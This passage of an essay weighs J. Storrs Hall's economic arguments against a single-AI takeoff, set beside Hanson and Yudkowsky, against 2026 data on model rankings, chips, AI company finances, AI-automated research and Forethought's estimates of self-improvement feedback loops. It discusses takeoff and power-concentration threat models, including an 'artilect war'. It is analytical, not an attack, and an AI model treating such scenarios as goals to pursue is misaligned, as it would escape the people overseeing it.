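Hall's view was closer to Hanson's than to Yudkowsky's. In *Singularity, part 1*, published by the Foresight Institute, he called Hanson's 1998 paper *Is a singularity just around the corner* "now classic" and took from it the idea that cheap computing speeds up the economy only as far as other costs allow. If a factory uses a computer-controlled lathe, halving the computer's price each year helps little while the lathe, floor space and power stay expensive. One reader replied that Hall had misread the paper, and that Hanson's point was that greater intelligence would transform the economy but cheaper manufacturing would not.

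Hanson and Hall both expected machines to drive down the price of labour. Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, modelled an economy in which computers at first do only the few jobs that suit them best, and human wages rise. Once computers can do most jobs, wages can fall as fast as the price of computing. Hall made the same assumption when he calculated how many AIs the research field could hire.

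They disagreed about speed, and Hanson was the one who expected faster growth. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity* (2008), Hanson predicted a break more dramatic than the agricultural or industrial revolutions. By his estimates, economic growth had sped up about 250-fold with farming and 60-fold with industry. If machine intelligence brought a similar jump, he wrote, the world economy would go from doubling every 15 years to doubling in somewhere between a week and a month. (Dividing 15 years by those factors actually gives about three weeks to three months.)

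In the Foresight Institute's *Singularity, part 2*, Hall wrote that he found this "a bit hard to swallow". He argued that a series of equally large jumps would eventually make growth infinite, so the jumps should shrink. They had already shrunk from 250 to 60, a factor of about four, and another such drop gives a jump of 15, which means an economy that doubles every year. He expected the change to come in the 2020s, 2030s or 2040s and to take about a decade. Two past jumps are very little to extrapolate from, and Hall called part of the reasoning "a shot in the dark".

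Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* later summed up Hanson's 2008 position as a gradual revolution, in which many people build on one another's inventions. That describes how he thought the gains would spread, but it is misleading about his timing, because an economy that doubles every month might leave people little more time to react than Yudkowsky's lone AI would.

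Hall agreed with Yudkowsky that machines could improve themselves without a fixed limit, but, unlike Yudkowsky, he modeled this improvement on the scientific community, as he had in his 2007 article. In Foresight Institute's *Singularity, part 5*, he argued that talk of runaway self-improvement confuses a person's IQ, which is fairly stable through life, with the scientific community's knowledge, which keeps growing. A self-improving AI would "look a lot like the scientific community", only faster, and would follow the same path of discovery that people would have followed, but sooner.

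Yudkowsky thinks this leaves out the possibility of a better kind of mind. Hall answered that a well-organised group of people could in principle simulate any program people write, given enough centuries. This may be true, but a simulation that takes centuries would be little help to anyone who has to deal with the program this year. Hall then imagined putting 100,000 high-end human equivalents, each running 100 times faster than a person, into the head of one robot. He was willing to call that a "hyperhuman intellect", and it would do 10 million person-years of thinking a year under one owner's control.

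No known exchange includes all three men. The closest is Yudkowsky's February 2009 comment on the Foresight Institute reprint of Hall's paper, and no reply signed by Hall follows it.

Three weeks later Hall and Hanson were both on the programme of a workshop in Arlington, Virginia, after the second AGI conference. AGI-09's *The Future of AI* (2009) announced a talk by Hanson called "The Economics of AI", a panel on the possibility of a hard takeoff, and a debate between Hall and the AI researcher Hugo de Garis called "Artilect War or Utopia?" An artilect is de Garis's term for a godlike, massively intelligent machine. According to IEET's *Debate on AGI* (2009), Hall, by then president of the Foresight Institute, argued in a talk called "AGI: The Pathway to a Much, Much Better World" that AI would create a utopia. De Garis expected the rise of artilects to lead to the worst war in history,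 with billions of deaths. Such a war does not require one AI to outgrow the others, so Hall's economic case against a single-AI takeoff would not have answered de Garis.

Hall returned to the economics in his talk "The Economics of Singularity" at the fourth AGI conference in 2011. According to Foresight Institute's *Report on fourth conference on artificial general intelligence published*, the talk apparently continued the theme of his March 2009 posts. More than 200 people attended the conference, and several remarked that AGI had begun to feel like normal science.

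## Hall's argument against the record to December 2026

Hall wrote about AIs that earn a salary, buy upgrades and choose how to improve themselves. In 2026 companies still made those choices for the AIs they owned. His claims are therefore best checked against the leading companies, Anthropic (Claude), OpenAI (GPT) and Google (Gemini). Each combines people, programs and data centres in one project, and a single-AI takeoff would probably start inside such a project.

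### One AI or many

No company held the lead for long in the autumn of 2026. The testing company Artificial Analysis combines nine tests of knowledge, coding, science and office work into an Intelligence Index. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 ranked first when a new version of the index launched on 27 October (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Google took first place the next day (Artificial Analysis, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, 2026). Three weeks later Anthropic was ahead again, with OpenAI second (Artificial Analysis, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026) and Google third (Artificial Analysis, *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*, 2026).

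| Date in 2026 | First place | Score | Close rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 October | Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 58 | GPT-6 Astra, 57 |
| 28 October | Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | 59 | Claude Opus 5.5, 58 |
| 18 November | Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 65 | GPT-6.2 Astra, 62; Gemini 4 Neon, 61 |

Google had been far behind, but one release, Gemini 4 Argon, brought it level with OpenAI's best model. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reported that the model, tested at the end of September, scored 23 points more than Google's previous large model on the older version of the index.

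Which model leads also depends on the test. In October, six models each came first on at least one of the nine tests. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra tied for first that month on the research group Epoch AI's own index, according to *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026). In late November, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, biology and law.

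The makers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are behind these companies. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) measured how long such models took to match the scores of the best closed models. On 3 December the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the usual gap at about four months, and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a longer one in cybersecurity.

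These gaps may understate the real difference. When Artificial Analysis changed its index in October, the best open-weight model's measured distance from the leader grew from 3 points to 12. The new version has harder tests and keeps more of the answers private, so developers have less chance to tune their models to it.

Hall's 2007 forecast that no one group would control the process had therefore held as of December 2026, at least among public models. A group three to seven months behind the leader is a serious competitor as long as progress continues at its recent pace.

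### Chips

Hall advised an AI to buy its hardware unless it was a hardware expert, and the leading AI companies mostly buy theirs. Nvidia designs the processors that much of the industry uses. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them with machines from ASML in the Netherlands. Anthropic said in October 2025 that it ran Claude on processors from Nvidia, Google and Amazon, and that it would expand its use of Google's chips to as many as a million. Google sells Anthropic computing power even though the two compete for customers, much as Hall would have predicted.

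But some companies also design processors. Google has done so for over a decade, with help from the chip company Broadcom, and Amazon has its own line. OpenAI long relied on Nvidia, then announced in October 2025 that it would design processors with Broadcom and begin installing them in the second half of 2026. TSMC manufactures chips for Google, Amazon and Nvidia.

Hall's rule fits this division of labour better than his claim that an AI will always do better to buy. A company that knows exactly what its software needs can design a chip for it, and the design is worth its cost once the company needs enough chips. Google reached that point years ago, though Hall's single accountant never would. A factory is a much larger commitment, and AI companies have left that to specialists.

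### Earning a living

Hall assumed that an AI could spend about 10 per cent of its resources on improving itself, because it had to pay its way like any other business. According to The Energy Mag's *OpenAI’s Spending Reportedly Hit $34 Billion in 2025 as AI Race Intensified* (2026), OpenAI took in about $13 billion in 2025 and spent roughly $19 billion on research and development. That was more than half of its total spending and almost one and a half times its revenue.

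The gap was still wide in the third quarter of 2026. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*, gives figures for OpenAI and Anthropic:

| July to September 2026 | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $10 billion | $16.96 billion |
| Operating loss | $10.9 billion (adjusted) | $567 million |
| Adjusted operating margin | −109% | 15% |

Adjusted figures leave out some costs, such as stock-based pay. The revenues are not strictly comparable, because Anthropic counts sales through its cloud partners in full, while OpenAI counts only its share of some such sales.

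OpenAI spent about $2.09 for every dollar it earned, and that figure excludes some costs. Investors covered the difference. Their money had also given OpenAI a reserve of more than $73 billion in cash and securities early in the year, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tripled revenue to $5.7 billion in Q1*. In November it was raising more at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). OpenAI used less cash than it lost on paper in the first quarter, when its operating loss was $9.3 billion and it used $3.7 billion in cash.

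Hall left out investors who would pay for improvement years before it earned anything. This weakens his argument less than the sums involved suggest, because he had already calculated that a lone AI would fall behind even if it spent everything on itself. It matters more that OpenAI is one of a handful of large competitors, while Hall's AI was one researcher among 30,000.

Anthropic comes closer to Hall's picture of a business that pays for improvement by working for others. Both companies sell their AIs' labour and buy hardware with the proceeds, but they only partly follow his advice, because each develops its own AI software instead of buying a rival's. Hall was also right in 2007 that money and talent would speed up AI research before AI itself did.

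### Programmers first

Hall's clearest mistake was expecting programming to come late in the order in which machines would learn jobs. By March 2025 AI companies were already using AI to write code and analyse research papers, according to *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) by Forethought, a research group that studies the consequences of advanced AI. The best systems could beat human experts at some AI research tasks with a two-hour limit, though people did better when they had more time.

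Later models could complete professional programming work. The coding company Cognition built FrontierCode 2.0 from 132 tasks in open-source projects, and grades each attempt on whether the project's maintainer would merge the change. Artificial Analysis reported that Claude Opus 5.5 led in October 2026 with 46 per cent. GPT-6 Astra scored 63 per cent on Terminal-Bench-Science, which tests AIs on scientific research workflows.

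These scores measure performance on well-defined tasks, so they do not show how much AI speeds up a company's research, where someone still has to decide which tasks are worth doing and check the results.

That work may be harder to hand over to AI. Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks drawn from its own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles. Mantell and Stewart reported in October that the models could not yet automate Epoch's work. A program that writes code well but chooses research questions badly speeds up its developers' work without replacing them.

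Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) offers some reasons why programming came so early, none of which applies to truck driving. Software work is entirely virtual, and AI companies can generate the training data themselves. They can also observe their own working methods directly, and they gain most from automating the work that improves their product soonest.

Hall's error matters because he was relying on AI programmers to arrive late, giving society a long time to adapt. But by early 2025, AI was helping its makers develop better AI.

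### From one scientist to thousands

Hall argued that the first AI scientist would add just one more member to the field. A rough calculation shows that a lab could now pay for many copies at once. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* gives an average time of 44.1 minutes and an average cost of $26.54 for each task in its index. That is about $36 an hour, or $316,000 a year for a copy that works around the clock. At that price, OpenAI's 2025 research budget would pay for 60,000 copies, twice the total number of researchers in Hall's example.

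The calculation does not mean that OpenAI could get the work of 60,000 AI researchers. Fable 5.2 may not be able to do everything a researcher does, the copies would need computing power for experiments as well as to run, and suppliers might not be able to provide that much capacity at the list price. But if a later model can do the whole job at a similar cost, its developer will be able to run thousands of AI scientists from the start.

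Forethought also argues that soon after AI can do all the work of AI research, companies will be able to run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human ones. If 1,000 copies each work on a problem for 20 hours, they put in 20,000 hours in total, which is about ten years of full-time work for one more scientist. They can finish that work in a day if the problem divides neatly among them.

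Hall's reply that everyone else can hire the same AIs still holds for Fable 5.2. Anyone with enough money can rent it, so it adds to the research capacity of Anthropic's rivals too.

### Models that are not for sale

A company with a leading model does not have to sell it to everyone. When Gemini 4 Carbon took first place in October, Google was offering it only to selected users, as it had with Gemini 4 Argon. That let Google earn money from the models while choosing who could use them. A company could go further and use its best model only for its own research.

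This would weaken the trade premise at its most important point, because rivals could hire only a weaker workforce. The company would still benefit from trade, since it could use revenue from an older model to buy chips and run the better model on them.

A company with investors to repay has a strong incentive to sell its models, and if several companies held models back, none of them would necessarily be alone in the lead. But the measured gaps between competitors cover only the models that outsiders can test. If Anthropic or OpenAI has unreleased models well ahead of its public ones, open-weight developers are further behind than Raschka's figure of 93 days.

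### A loop that needs no new chips

Hall's argument is strongest when improvement requires better hardware. An AI that designs a faster chip still has to wait for someone to manufacture it, and every rival can buy from the same factories. A software improvement needs no manufacturer, and its owner can keep it secret. For example, a training method that needs half the computing power for the same result in effect doubles its owner's stock of chips immediately.

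Hall assumed that software and hardware improve at roughly the same rate, about 60 per cent a year. Software has since improved faster. Forethought estimates that the efficiency of large language models doubles about every six months, which is a fourfold improvement each year.

Forethought distinguishes three feedback loops through which AI could speed up its own progress. It measures them in "effective compute", which combines computing power with the efficiency of the software that uses it.

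| Loop | Work that AI takes over | Main delay | Chance that progress accelerates | Possible gain before physical limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | AI research | About three months to train a new model | About 50% | 10^12 |
| Chip technology | Research at firms such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML | Many months to adapt factories and make the chips | About 65% | 10^6 |
| Chip production | Building and running chip factories | Years to build a factory | About 80% | 10^5 on Earth |

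Forethought estimates that combining the first two loops raises the chance of acceleration to about 75 per cent, and combining all three to about 90 per cent. The loop most likely to start first is also the one most likely to slow down. Forethought calls its numbers very rough, and they assume that regulation, conflict and other human obstacles do not interfere.

Acceleration depends on how much increasing research effort improves the software, a narrower version of the quantity Yudkowsky wanted to estimate in 2013. If doubling the effort more than doubles the software's quality, the improved AIs produce the next doubling sooner, but if it less than doubles the quality, each doubling takes longer. Forethought cites Davidson and Houlden's (2025) estimate that each doubling of thinking effort produces 1.2 doublings of output, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6.

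That range covers very different futures. Suppose that AIs do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, that their total effort grows in proportion to the quality of their software, and that the first doubling takes six months. Ten doublings, a roughly thousandfold improvement, would then take:

| Doublings of output per doubling of effort | Each doubling compared with the one before | Time for ten doublings |
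|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2.8 times as long | About 9,000 years |
| 1.0 | The same | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 11% shorter | 3 years and 2 months |
| 3.6 | 39% shorter | 1 year and 3 months |

Software progress would accelerate at the central estimate but would not be instantaneous. At the low end, it would stop almost at once. The evidence is compatible with both ends of the range, so Forethought's 50 per cent should be read as meaning that Forethought does not know whether the true value is above or below 1.0.

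The fast cases also leave out the time it takes to train a model. In the bottom row, a doubling soon takes less than three months, so the AI would have to wait for its successor to finish training. Forethought answers that more efficient algorithms can shorten training runs too.

Scarce computing power is a more serious obstacle. AIs that do research learn what works by running experiments, which use the same chips the AIs run on. If a company runs ten times as many AI researchers on the same number of chips, each can run at most a tenth as many experiments. Past a certain point, extra researchers would mostly be waiting for chips. The estimate of 1.2 concerns thinking effort, so it overstates the strength of the loop if more thinking cannot make up for missing experiments.

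Forethought replies that past improvements have also reduced the computing power each experiment needs, so a fixed stock of chips supports more experiments every year. Better researchers might also choose their experiments more carefully. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tested whether research labour can substitute for computing power, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. In their basic model, it could. When they accounted for the growing size of frontier experiments, the two became complements, so more of one was of little use without more of the other. Four companies over ten years provide too little data to choose between the models.

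If computing power is the bottleneck, Hall's argument regains much of its strength, because a company that wants to improve faster has to buy more chips from suppliers that also serve its rivals. Forethought similarly expects a software-only intelligence explosion to concentrate power among the owners of AI chips and algorithms, while an explosion that also needs better chips would spread power across the companies and countries that make them.

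A fast software loop would also make a lead of a few months matter more. Forethought estimates that the effective compute behind the best models has recently doubled about every three months, so a rival 93 days behind has roughly half as much as the leader. If progress became ten times as fast and the rival were still 93 days behind, the leader would be ten doublings ahead, with about 1,000 times as much effective compute. The delay would shrink if the rival could use equally good AIs in its own research, but it could not rent them from a leader that kept its best models for itself.
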